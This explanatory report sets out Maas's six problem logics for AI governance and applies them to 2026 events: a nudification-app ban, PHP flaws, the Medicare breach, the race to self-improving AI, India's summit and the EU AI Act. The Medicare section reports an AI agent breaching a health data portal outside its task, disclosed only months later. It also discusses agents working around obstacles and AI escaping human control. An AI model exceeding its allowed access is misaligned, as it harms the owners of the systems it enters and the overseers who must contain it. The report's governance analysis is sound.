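# Matthijs Maas's six problem logics for AI governance

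## What the six problem logics are and where they come from

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards and practices through which governments, companies and other bodies try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. It deals with problems as different as a biased hiring tool, a forged video, a driverless car crash and an arms race between states. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, proposed sorting such problems by how the harm (or the missed benefit) comes about, regardless of the technology involved. He calls each kind of problem a "problem logic" and distinguishes six: ethical challenges, security threats, safety risks, structural shifts, common benefits and governance disruption.

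Sorting the problems is useful because a remedy for one kind may do little for another. For example, a law that deters criminals does little to prevent a machine from failing by accident. Nor does better engineering help much when two states race each other because neither trusts the other to stop.

### The thesis, the chapter and the book

Maas set out the six problem logics in chapter 4.4 of his doctoral thesis, which he submitted to the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law in September 2020 and presented in April 2021. About two years after submitting it, he shared it online in a post titled *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*. In the post, he describes three kinds of change that any global AI regime will have to cope with.

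AI's capabilities and uses keep changing, which puts constant pressure on older treaties and legal norms. Maas studies this pressure through sociotechnical change, meaning a change that a technology makes possible in what people do or how they relate to one another. AI may also alter international law from the inside, for instance when states use it to monitor or contest treaties. Maas calls this governance disruption. Finally, over two decades, world politics has moved towards regime complexity, where many overlapping international institutions deal with one issue and none is in charge. The six problem logics belong to the work on sociotechnical change, although one of them is also called governance disruption, the same name Maas gives to the strand of his thesis about changes to international law.

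*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* followed in June 2021 as a stand-alone chapter. It is narrower than the thesis, covering only the sociotechnical strand, but more directly useful to a regulator. It considers national as well as international rules and ends with how the approach could help with the triage, tailoring, timing and design of AI policy. It became chapter 18 of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

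Oxford University Press published the longest version, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, in autumn 2025, in print and as a free download. Chesterman (2026) writes in a review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, that Maas expanded the thesis to cover the mass adoption of AI after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 and the excitement over AI agents in 2025. The book has more than 600 pages and over 3,000 footnotes, and covers civilian AI, military AI, and what Maas calls "advanced" AI, where misuse or mistakes could do damage on a much larger scale. Maas is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Institute for Law & AI in Boston.

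Most of the revisions between versions were outside the scheme itself. The book has newer cases and a broader scope, but it keeps the three kinds of change from the thesis, and all three texts have six problem logics. Before he began the rewrite, Maas judged that most of the thesis had held up "very well, fairly well, or functionally well", though he said he would refine a number of its conclusions. That judgment should count for little because he was assessing his own work. Still, a scheme that sorts problems by how harm arises ought to outlast a generation of AI systems, and Maas evidently saw no need to add a seventh category after ChatGPT.

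### Two siloed approaches and an alternative

Maas thinks existing AI regulation tends to start from one of two places. He considers both important, but objects that the people working from each are too often cut off from those working from the other.

A technology-centric regulator writes separate rules for each AI application, such as driverless cars or chatbots. Beatriz Rayón-Viña of the University of Oviedo explains Maas's objection to this approach in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026). People who focus on an algorithm's novelty, he argues, overestimate how exceptional it is and underestimate its continuity with familiar problems such as market power, inequality and the capture of regulators by industry. Legislators who write laws for one application at a time then treat visible symptoms, while the same underlying pattern recurs in the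 next sector.

A law-centric regulator starts from the existing fields of law and asks how AI affects each one. Lawyers learn to think this way early. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses recalls that the most interesting puzzles at law school often paired a technology with a doctrine: e-commerce with contract law, organ transplantation with property law, computer hacking with criminal law. Such work is necessary, but a problem that falls between two fields may go unaddressed, and specialists in one field can easily miss that colleagues in others are struggling with the same problem.

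Maas's alternative, meant to complement both, is to ask how, when and why AI applications produce sociotechnical change. He takes this approach from a body of scholarship known as "TechLaw". In *The technology triad* (2023), Maas and the ethicist Jeroen Hopster describe TechLaw as the study of how law and technology influence each other's development. Its practitioners do not accept the common premise that law can never keep up with technology.

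The central idea comes from Bennett Moses. Lawyers usually ask how to regulate a particular technology. She wants them to ask instead how existing legal frameworks should change, given that people are now making new things, doing new things and forming new networks. She calls this "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change". Leenes (2026) quotes her at length on this in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation.

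Leenes's example of a self-driving vehicle illustrates the difference. The vehicle's brand, colour and number of wheels are irrelevant to a regulator, but its lack of a driver in the traditional sense may well matter, because much of traffic law consists of duties that fall on drivers. Leenes adds that in most cases the law regulates the use of a technology rather than the technology itself. Maas makes the same point jokingly in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, an interview he conducted with himself, when he names "technology" as the most misused word in technology law.

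### Four levels, from techniques to social impacts

Maas separates AI into four levels, which he calls a "sociotechnical stack", to find the change that matters. As Rayón-Viña describes the stack, the bottom level is computational techniques, the algorithms and methods that make machine decisions faster or more accurate. These techniques produce capabilities, which are functions that can complement or replace what a human does. Applications are the uses people make of those capabilities in particular domains and industries. The top level is sociotechnical impacts, where applications change human behaviour, social relations and the distribution of power.

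Facial recognition illustrates all four levels. The technique is a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) trained on photographs of faces. The capability is matching a face in a crowd to a name. One application is a police camera at a railway station. The impact might be that people stop attending demonstrations because they expect the police to identify them. The same technique also helps doctors read scans, and the same capability unlocks phones, so a regulator who looks only at the technique and capability can learn little about whether anything is wrong.

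According to Rayón-Viña, the framework's proper object of regulation is its top level, the transformation of social life. Chesterman's account of the book's later chapters differs slightly. He reports that Maas doubts the value of banning AI techniques, because they either have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond neatly to identifiable harms. Bans on particular uses have a better historical record, but they require someone to specify the harm. For advanced AI, Maas proposes focusing on capabilities, which are on the second level.

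These accounts are compatible if the reason for a rule and its target can lie on different levels. A regulator may act because of a social impact but find it most workable to attach the obligation at a lower level. Chesterman notes that Maas draws on the history of earlier technologies for examples of the advantages and drawbacks of aiming rules "upstream", at the developers of a model, or "downstream", at those who deploy and use it.

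### When a change justifies new regulation

Many sociotechnical changes need no new law. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, a comparison of judge-made law and legislation, Bennett Moses points out that all conduct is already subject to law, including conduct that technology assists. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or an advanced device. She writes that most technological developments do not create a need for the law to "catch up".

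People still call for new rules, which Leenes describes as a knee-jerk reaction and sometimes a self-interested one. In 2016 the head of Google's self-driving car programme urged the US Congress to replace a patchwork of state laws with a single national framework. Leenes remarks that companies that ask for regulation in this way generally want rules that benefit them.

Legal scholars have tended to argue about such calls in terms of novelty. Crootof and Ard describe the two sides in *Structuring Techlaw*. Some scholars hold that a technology's exceptional features require new law or even a new legal regime, and others reply that it has no such features and that existing law will do. Maas instead tests whether the change in what people do, or in how they relate to one another, creates a real rationale for new regulation. An old technique can therefore pass his test once it becomes cheap enough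 for everyone to use, even though a very novel machine can fail it.

Rules can stop fitting the situations they govern in several ways. Some contain an assumption that used to be safe. Chesterman notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and that traffic law in many states makes it a crime to leave a car unattended, so legislators must amend both before autonomous ships and cars can operate. Other rules reach too far once habits change. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 made sharing a password with one's spouse punishable by jail. In other cases, it is unclear which rule applies. Hopster and Maas give the example of cryptocurrencies, which different regulators have classified as currencies, securities and commodities.

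Hopster and Maas list three remedies for a misfit, and only one of them is a new statute. Courts and officials can apply existing rules by analogy, as when they treat autonomous weapons under the law that covers other weapons. They can also extend or modify a rule, which some rules make easy. US copyright law, for example, restricts unauthorised copying "by any method now known or later developed". Or legislators can write new rules, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Hopster and Maas say that no single response is right in general.

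They also separate problems that existing norms can settle from harder problems that put the norms themselves in doubt. For example, the laws of war can settle whether a given autonomous weapon is permitted. But some scholars argue that these laws stop making sense if such weapons leave no human responsible for a killing.

Maas applies the test to AI with some restraint. On Chesterman's reading, he holds that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities already under familiar jurisdictions, unlike space travel or the early internet, which opened up territory with no law of its own. The test requires judgement, which is hardest when it would be most useful. Maas draws here on the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a regulator can act easily but does not know the risks, and by the time the risks are clear, dealing with them has become expensive. So a regulator who finds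 no case for new rules today may have to run the test again in a few years.

### The six logics

If a change calls for a response, the next question is what kind of problem it is. Rayón-Viña considers this question the framework's most interesting contribution. A regulator can identify which logic prevails in a given case and choose legal or institutional tools to match, instead of compiling generic lists of principles. The table lists Maas's six categories. Its questions are paraphrases, and its responses are familiar examples of suitable tools, not pairings quoted from Maas.

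| Problem logic | Question | One typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical challenges | Which rights, values or moral interests does this use of AI threaten? | Apply human rights and anti-discrimination law to decisions that rely on AI |
| Security threats | Who could misuse or attack this system, and how? | Restrict access to dangerous capabilities |
| Safety risks | Can people rely on this system and control it? | Require testing before release, and hold producers liable for defects |
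| Structural shifts | How does AI change the incentives and choices that actors face? | Negotiate mutual restraint, as in arms control |
| Common benefits | Which widely shared good will not come about unless actors coordinate? | Fund and run projects jointly across borders |
| Governance disruption | Which laws or institutions does AI unsettle? | Write rules in technology-neutral terms and review them regularly |

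Security threats differ from safety risks in that someone intends the harm. Structural shifts cause harm through sensible reactions to a changed situation, and require no attacker or malfunction. In the common benefits logic, the loss is a missed benefit. Governance disruption concerns the tools of regulation, so it can hinder responses to any of the other five problems.

The categories can overlap in a single application. Facial recognition raises an ethical challenge if it misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others, a security threat if thieves steal the database of faces, and a safety risk if officers arrest people based on a match that nobody has checked. It may also bring a structural shift if reluctant police forces adopt it because their neighbours have. A more accurate algorithm would help with the misidentifications but would not protect the database.

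## Ethical challenges, security threats and safety risks in three cases

Maas writes in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* that the six logics appear around AI issues across domains. Three 2026 events from quite different domains fit the first three logics: an EU ban on apps that make fake nude images, an emergency repair of the web programming language PHP, and an AI agent's breach of an Australian health data portal. All three happened after Maas's book, so this report applies his scheme to them, and he might sort them differently. The causes and remedies discussed with each logic are also not his.

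### Ethical challenges and the nudification ban

An AI application poses an ethical challenge when it threatens people's rights, values or moral interests. It can do so without malfunctioning or being attacked. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, may work as advertised and still lead an employer to turn women away unfairly, because it learned from years of hiring decisions that favoured men.

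Part of the cause is usually social. The people who build and buy such a system are rarely the people it harms, so they have little reason to look for the harm and may not know about it. The remedy depends on whether the system can be used for the same purpose in an acceptable way. The hiring software can, so the employer could pay an outsider to audit it, correct it, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person. If the use is wrong in itself, an audit can't fix it, and a ban is the more natural response.

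Neither remedy always requires a new law. Chesterman argues that regulators can uphold norms against bias just by making sure existing human rights norms apply to AI. The EU decided to go further on fake nudes.

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked. An EU ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators had added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, through an amending law called the AI Act Omnibus. The Irish politician Michael McNamara led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. He was the amendment's rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the European Parliament.

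The provision, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits placing a nudification system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. It covers any AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities.

Consent determines whether the practice is lawful. It must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover that particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posts beach photographs has therefore not consented to this use of them, and letting a partner make one such picture does not give permission for a second. A companion provision bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million, or up to 7%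 of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the ban does not outlaw most image generators, even though many of them could produce a nude if a user found the right words. Providers may not place AI systems on the EU market unless the systems have adequate technical safeguards against the creation of such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. The maker of a general image generator can thus keep selling it by blocking these requests. The maker of an app that only undresses strangers has no such option, so the rule in effect prohibits that app.

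The ban prohibits a use of the technique, not the technique itself. The methods that fill in a naked body also repair scratched family photographs, and banning the methods would have stopped both. Legislators could specify the harm in one long sentence because hardly anyone defends the practice and consent is a workable test. It would be much harder for them to specify the harm done by, for example, a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking.

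Nudification apps could also be classed as a security threat, because many of their users set out to humiliate or blackmail someone. But the quoted wording applies whatever the user's motive. It covers an app that people use only for jokes as well as one that people use for extortion, and both are unlawful because the person in the picture did not consent. A regulator who thought only about malicious users would pursue them one at a time while the company kept selling the app.

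Treating the apps as a safety risk would be worse, because they do not malfunction, and a more reliable app produces more convincing nudes. Labels would do little either. They help viewers tell a fake from a photograph, but a picture can still humiliate the person in it when every viewer knows it is fake. Jarovsky notes that a grace period for labelling ended on the day the ban took effect. Providers of generative AI systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. The maximum fine for failing to do so is €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the maximum for nudification.

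The ban is only days old, so it is too early to say whether it works. Enforcement will be hardest where the seller is outside the EU or where someone runs a downloaded model at home.

### Security threats and the PHP flaws

In a security threat, someone misuses an AI system or attacks one. AI can be the attacker's tool, as when a criminal clones a manager's voice to order a bank transfer. It can be the target, as when a spammer tampers with the examples a mail filter learns from. It can also be part of the defence, as when the bank uses it to spot the unusual transfer and hold it.

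The underlying cause of a security threat is that somebody stands to gain from the harm, and AI makes it cheaper to attempt. Weak defences often have a social cause too, because the organisation that would pay for better ones is not always the one harmed by a break-in.

Governments can prosecute attackers or try to keep the most capable models out of their hands. According to Chesterman, worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration in 2026 to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models (the most advanced ones) before their release. Chesterman puts "regulation" in inverted commas here because companies took part voluntarily and the government classified its benchmarking process. Potential victims can protect themselves by repairing their software, limiting who has access to it, and keeping backups.

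In the PHP case, people worried about attackers, and the defence depended entirely on the potential victims. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

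This is a security threat because the flaws would have done little damage unless an adversary tried to exploit them. Defenders used AI, and people feared that attackers would too, but the target was PHP, which is ordinary software. An authority that looked for security threats only inside AI products would therefore have missed this one.

Emergency fixes and restricted access both protect victims, which was probably the right priority because nobody knew who the attackers would be, and police investigations take far longer than the few days that mattered. A general restriction on capable models would also have had a serious drawback in this case, because the researchers needed such models for the audits. If they had lost access, the flaws would have remained until someone else found them, perhaps with worse intentions. Developers can lessen the problem by giving vetted defenders access first,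 although someone then has to decide who counts as a defender.

By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The successful attacks show that the danger was real. The lack of reported mass attacks may mean that site owners patched in time or that the fear of AI-aided attackers was exaggerated, but five days is a short time to judge from.

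The flaws were a security threat, although they could easily have been classified as a safety risk because a software flaw is a kind of defect. The distinction matters most for the timing of the announcement. Engineers who discover a fault in a car's brakes should tell drivers at once, because an announcement does not make brakes fail more often. But attackers can learn where to look from an announcement about a flaw in PHP, so developers have good reason to keep the flaw quiet until they have a fix, and to hurry if it becomes public.

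Liability, a standard remedy for defective products, would also have been awkward to apply. PHP is free software, and suing its contributors would not have repaired any websites. Legally requiring site owners to install critical fixes promptly seems more useful.

### Safety risks and the Medicare breach

A safety risk arises when an AI system could cause unintended harm because people cannot rely on it or control it. A driverless car may mistake a pale lorry for open sky. A diagnostic program may do well in the hospital that supplied its training data but miss tumours in another with different scanners.

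Such failures are only partly due to engineering. Staff who have seen a program give the right answer many times tend to stop checking it, and companies in a hurry to sell may release a product before they understand where it fails. There are three familiar kinds of remedy. Human control means that a person can supervise the system and stop it. Safety engineering covers testing, limits on what the system can reach, and designs that fail harmlessly. Liability makes the producer or the operator pay for damage, which gives them a reason to take human control and safety engineering seriously.

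Maas sorts problems by how the harm comes about, so the logic of safety risks seems to fit the scheme better if it includes AI systems that damage only data. An operator can lose control of a system in much the same way whether it then damages data or physical objects. Rayón-Viña lists this logic as "physical safety risks", which suggests cars and factory robots and would put damage to data under another logic.

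The Medicare breach fits only under this broader reading. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

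The case is a safety risk, assuming that nobody told the agent to break in and that its operator had set it to work on something else but failed to keep it within bounds. For the people who run the portal, it was also a security breach, and they needed to close the gap regardless of who or what had come through it. The two descriptions lead to different repairs. A stronger portal protects only Medicare, whereas better limits on the agent would also protect the next organisation whose website an agent comes across.

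An investigator who treated the breach only as hacking would also look for a culprit. Many computer crimes require intent, so if no person meant to enter the portal, a prosecution might fail and the investigator might close the case. It would be more useful to ask about the agent's design, including what it could access and whether it needed a person's approval before entering someone else's system, and about how soon its operator noticed the breach.

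The gap of about three months is arguably more troubling than the breach. In the PHP case, the researchers reported the flaws to the people who could repair them, and keeping the flaws secret from everyone else gave those people time to fix them. In the Medicare case, the owner of the affected system was among those not told, and that kind of secrecy protects only the company concerned.

Australia's government was still working out its response in November, when Information Age described it as planning a crackdown. Liability looks like the weakest of the familiar remedies here because compensation normally depends on the damage. If the direct effects were minor, OpenAI would owe little for an incident that might have been serious in other circumstances. A duty to report incidents quickly, with a penalty for failing to do so, avoids this problem because it also covers near misses. Limits on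 what an agent can do without a person's approval would apply earlier, before an incident occurred.

Chesterman thinks existing product liability law can handle ordinary safety requirements if governments make it apply to AI. For systems that might escape human control altogether, he wants international red lines, and he considers their absence the main gap in global AI governance. A minor breach of one portal is much less serious than such an escape, but it makes the risk less abstract, because an operator that cannot keep an agent out of a health database has not yet shown that it could contain a more capable one.

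### Intent and the choice of remedy

Security threats and safety risks are easy to confuse because they can cause the same damage. A leak of medical records can harm a patient just as much if it was accidental as if it was deliberate. Intent still affects which remedy is appropriate, because people who intend harm respond to defences.

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. If inputs arrive more or less at random, it will fail about once in a million uses, which is good enough for many purposes. But an attacker who discovers the bad input can make the system fail every time by submitting it repeatedly. Safety engineers can therefore often work with averages and learn from past accidents, while security engineers have to consider the worst case and an opponent who will try something else once they have fixed one weakness.

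Intent also determines whether liability can help. Having to pay for accidents gives a manufacturer a reason to test its cars better, but the manufacturer's liability does not deter a criminal gang. Investigators may not know at first whether harm was accidental or intended. Chesterman proposes minimal transparency rules that would keep an AI system's actions traceable to a person, a company or a state. Such rules would help in both kinds of case, because investigators need to know who was behind the system before they can establish intent.

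AI agents make it harder to distinguish security threats from safety risks. An agent can search for a way around an obstacle as persistently as a human attacker, even if the person who started it never wanted that. Lawyers have not settled whether such a program can intend anything, and Rayón-Viña lists the attribution of intent among the legal matters that, on Maas's account, AI redefines. Regulators need not wait for an answer. If an agent can find the one input in a million by itself, its developers should test and confine it as if it were an attacker. Responsibility can still fall on the company that built or ran the agent, as it does for safety risks, because there may be no criminal to find.

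## Structural shifts, common benefits and governance disruption in three cases

AI can leave people worse off than they could have been even when nobody breaks a rule and no machine fails. The other three logics cover such problems. The race to build self-improving AI fits the logic of structural shifts, India's 2026 AI summit fits common benefits, and the troubled history of the EU's AI Act fits governance disruption. As with the earlier cases, Maas might classify them differently.

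### Structural shifts and the race to self-improving AI

AI causes a structural shift when it changes the incentives and choices that actors face. In a 2024 talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Maas gives the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as an example of "misuse or structural risks".

As an example of a structural shift, suppose one nuclear power uses AI to detect a missile launch and prepare a response in two minutes instead of ten. Its rival fears being too slow in a crisis and automates as well. Both systems may work as designed, and both governments only wanted to protect themselves. But their leaders now have two minutes to question a false alarm instead of ten, which makes an accidental war more likely.

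Maas considers confidence-building measures useful for such risks. These measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of military exercises, help rivals avoid misreading each other. In his talk, he also lists arms control as a possible goal for particular military AI systems, but does not tie it specifically to structural risks. States could easily combine the two in the nuclear case by agreeing never to let AI decide on a launch and telling each other how their warning systems work. Chesterman reports that a red line against AI in nuclear command and control appears to be gaining support.

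Companies that develop AI can end up in a similar position. Self-improving AI would do much of the work of building its own successors, so the first company to have it might gain a lead that its rivals could never close. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). That decision can be read as a failure of character or, under the structural logic, as a response to competition, since a company that pauses alone gives up more as its competitors get closer. The structural reading does not excuse the company, but it suggests that more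 scrupulous managers would have faced the same pressure.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why ordinary safety rules may not be enough. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and careful testing would delay either of them by six months. If both test, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only one tests, it loses. A company that skips the tests can also expect to pay 20 in damages for accidents. If its rival tests, a company gets 80 by skipping and 50 by testing. If its rival skips, it gets 30 by skipping and nothing by testing. Both companies therefore skip the tests and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both tested.

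In this example, liability would work if the expected damages were above 50. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to deter the largest disasters. A government that imposed a severe penalty alone would also put its companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones, so it faces much the same choice as the companies did. Rules against misuse do not help, because nobody in the example is misusing anything.

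An untested system is still a safety risk, and testing is still the right remedy. The structural problem is that companies may skip the tests even when they know this.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

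Disclosure and independent checks come close to confidence-building measures. A company that can see its rivals testing has less reason to fear that testing will put it behind. But in the example above, a company gains by skipping the tests even when it knows that its rival is careful, so the compact would also need a commitment to hold back in defined circumstances and a penalty for breaking it. None of the four topics limits the pace of development, though negotiators could perhaps add a limit under human oversight.

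The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China belong to it. An agreement among cautious countries with few leading developers would do little about the race. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. That order suits a structural problem, and also a government that would rather not legislate yet. But some national rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would be useful even if no other country copied them.

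The feasibility of anything stronger is disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. It proposes new models, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Maas also argues that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, could not safeguard AI systems in the same way and would need extremely intrusive powers of oversight.

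It might also arrive too late. According to the history Maas cites, states founded the IAEA in 1957, the agency took about a decade to assume a leading role in non-proliferation, and its inspectors did not gain significantly greater powers until 1997. A weak compact in 2027 could be worth having if governments use it to begin negotiating a stronger one.

### Common benefits and the India summit

The common benefits logic is about good things that don't happen because nobody coordinates them. For example, ten countries might share a language that speech-recognition software handles badly. A public collection of recordings would cost 10 million dollars and be worth 2 million to each country, or 20 million in total. But no single country will spend 10 million to get 2 million back, so the recordings never get made.

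The people concerned may see little difference between a missed benefit and a harm, though one could object that a missed benefit wrongs nobody and that governments have enough to do preventing harm. A patient whose tumour goes unnoticed because nobody developed a screening tool for her clinic is as ill as one whose screening tool failed. Governments already deal with the cause of missed benefits when they fund lighthouses and basic research, because those who benefit would not pay enough on their own. Prohibitions are of little use because there is no conduct to prohibit.

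Maas's 2024 talk includes several responses that fit this logic, although he does not present them under that name. Common standards let products from different countries work together. States could do research jointly, as they do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. AI companies could sign a "Windfall Clause", a promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Joint research is the better remedy when a useful tool does not exist yet, while a Windfall Clause helps when AI has made a few companies rich and most people have gained little.

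Chesterman notes that when the book treats AI governance as a global public good, it is mainly concerned with setting standards and constraining bad actors. This is narrower than the common benefits logic suggests, because good rules are a public good but will not produce a screening tool.

India's 2026 AI summit stressed impact and the distribution of benefits. The series began in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, after which several countries set up safety institutes. By 2025, Chesterman writes, the theme had changed to "AI Action", and many attendees found that year's meeting more like a trade show. The focus on distribution addressed a real imbalance. According to a United Nations estimate quoted by Chesterman, in 2024 only the wealthy G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred states were party to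 none.

A summit about the benefits of AI can easily become a sales event. If a company builds a data centre because it expects enough paying customers, the host country may well be pleased, but the market supplied that benefit without the summit. A fair test of any project announced there is whether it would have gone ahead anyway. Computing time for universities that cannot afford it would probably pass, but a declaration that AI should benefit everyone would not, because governments never disagreed about that.

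Funding is harder to arrange because each government does best if the others pay, and a summit cannot tax anyone. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed global AI governance at its 2024 Summit of the Future, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutional structures. CERN deals with this problem by charging its member states according to national income. A CERN-style AI project would need a similar rule, and a later summit could be judged by whether governments had agreed on one.

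The unequal distribution of AI's benefits is arguably unfair, so it could also be treated as an ethical challenge. But the usual remedies for discrimination would not produce the missing recordings. If a software company ignores a language because few of its speakers can pay, a customer or a subsidy would help more than an audit.

### Governance disruption and the EU AI Act

Governance disruption means that AI unsettles the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Maas set out three forms of it in the 2019 article *International Law Does Not Compute*, and the book still uses them.

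In the first form, development, AI exposes a gap or grey area in the law that lawmakers have to patch. One example is the old definition of a ship as a "manned" vessel.

Displacement means that AI takes over some of the work of law. In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, Maas (2021) describes three ways this could happen. States could automate rule-making and dispute settlement, automate monitoring and enforcement, or replace legal rules with technical controls on behaviour. For example, if software prevents a drone from flying near an airport, nobody has to enforce a ban.

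Destruction is the erosion of existing rules. Rayón-Viña explains that this can happen when the law fails to adapt, either because political interests block reform or because old concepts do not fit. Cyberweapons, for instance, lack a clear physical signature that regulators could identify. Erosion can also happen when someone uses AI as an "anti-law weapon", for example to undermine trust in elections or exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions.

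In 2019, Maas thought that international law could in principle develop to accommodate many of the challenges AI poses, but he expected the gaps to be hard to patch in practice. He thought an automated international law was unlikely, and he expected AI to give powerful states capabilities that would weaken their reasons for complying with international law.

The AI Act is mostly an example of development. The European Commission's draft, published in April 2021, placed the strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. In *Governments Must Shape AI Future*, the economists Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) recall that EU regulators hailed the draft as "future-proof", then had to scramble to update it when ChatGPT came out a year and a half later.

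ChatGPT was hard to fit into the draft because it has no single purpose. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) gives this generality and adaptability as one reason generative AI is a poor target for regulation. Another is that responsibility is spread along a chain of companies. A model's developer may not know that a customer has turned it into a hiring tool, and the customer may not know how it was trained. EU legislators responded by adding separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

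This was a patch, and it did not involve displacement because officials still write and enforce the rules. Much of the original draft also survived. Mazzucato and Gernone expect the Act's ban on AI in biometric policing to stay relevant however the technology changes, and they think the Act's fundamental principles will not need to change. The draft's assumption that an AI product has one main use became outdated fastest.

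The 2026 postponement is harder to interpret. The amending law that banned nudification apps also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Delay alone is weak evidence that AI has disrupted the law, because lobbying or late paperwork can delay rules on any subject. The case would begin to look like destruction if legislators kept postponing the duties until companies stopped preparing for them. So far it does not, and the EU can still act quickly when its members agree on the harm. The amendment came into force in July, and its nudification ban applied by December.

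### General rules and precise rules

The usual advice for avoiding such trouble is to write technology-neutral rules, which describe a result or a kind of conduct rather than a device. Rayón-Viña considers the difficulty of writing such rules perhaps the most problematic part of Maas's approach. General wording keeps a law from going out of date, but it may cover too much to work well. Precise wording is easier to apply consistently, at least until the technology changes.

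Precise rules can become outdated quickly. On his blog, criticalmaas, Maas mentions that the United States revised its thresholds for what counted as a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade. They rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001, more than a four-hundredfold increase. If officials had kept the first figure, they would have ended up controlling quite ordinary machines. Rules can also be worded too broadly, like the American computer law that reached even spouses who shared a password.

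The AI Act combines the two approaches. As adopted in 2024, it defines general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" in broad terms, by their capabilities. It then presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a figure companies can check. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* goes further and calls the EU's search for future-proof rules a fantasy. It recommends adaptive regulation, with modular rules, real-time monitoring and several triggers for action. This approach would probably have eased the scramble after ChatGPT. But companies need time to prepare for a rule, and every revision gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence it. Legislators used their power to amend the AI Act both to add the nudification ban and to postpone the high-risk duties.

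### A separate problem or a condition of the other five

Governance disruption may not belong in the list of six, because Maas's thesis and book also treat it as a separate lens. His 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, discusses AI's effects on "the tools of law and governance" alongside other conditions that affect whether governments can intervene.

There is a good argument for calling governance disruption a condition, since an outdated law does not usually hurt anyone by itself. The AI Act's failure to cover general-purpose models mattered because people might suffer unfair hiring decisions or unsafe products while the gap lasted, and those harms already belong to other logics. Hopster and Maas similarly write that disruption of the law's foundations can derail responses to more straightforward problems.

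Displacement is the main difficulty for this view. Suppose that a government replaces its asylum judges with a secure, reliable program that reaches the same decisions more quickly. Many people would still object that nobody has listened to the applicants and that no official will answer for the decisions. This objection concerns what makes the legal system legitimate, though one could also call it an ethical challenge. A remedy would have to say which legal tasks humans must keep doing.

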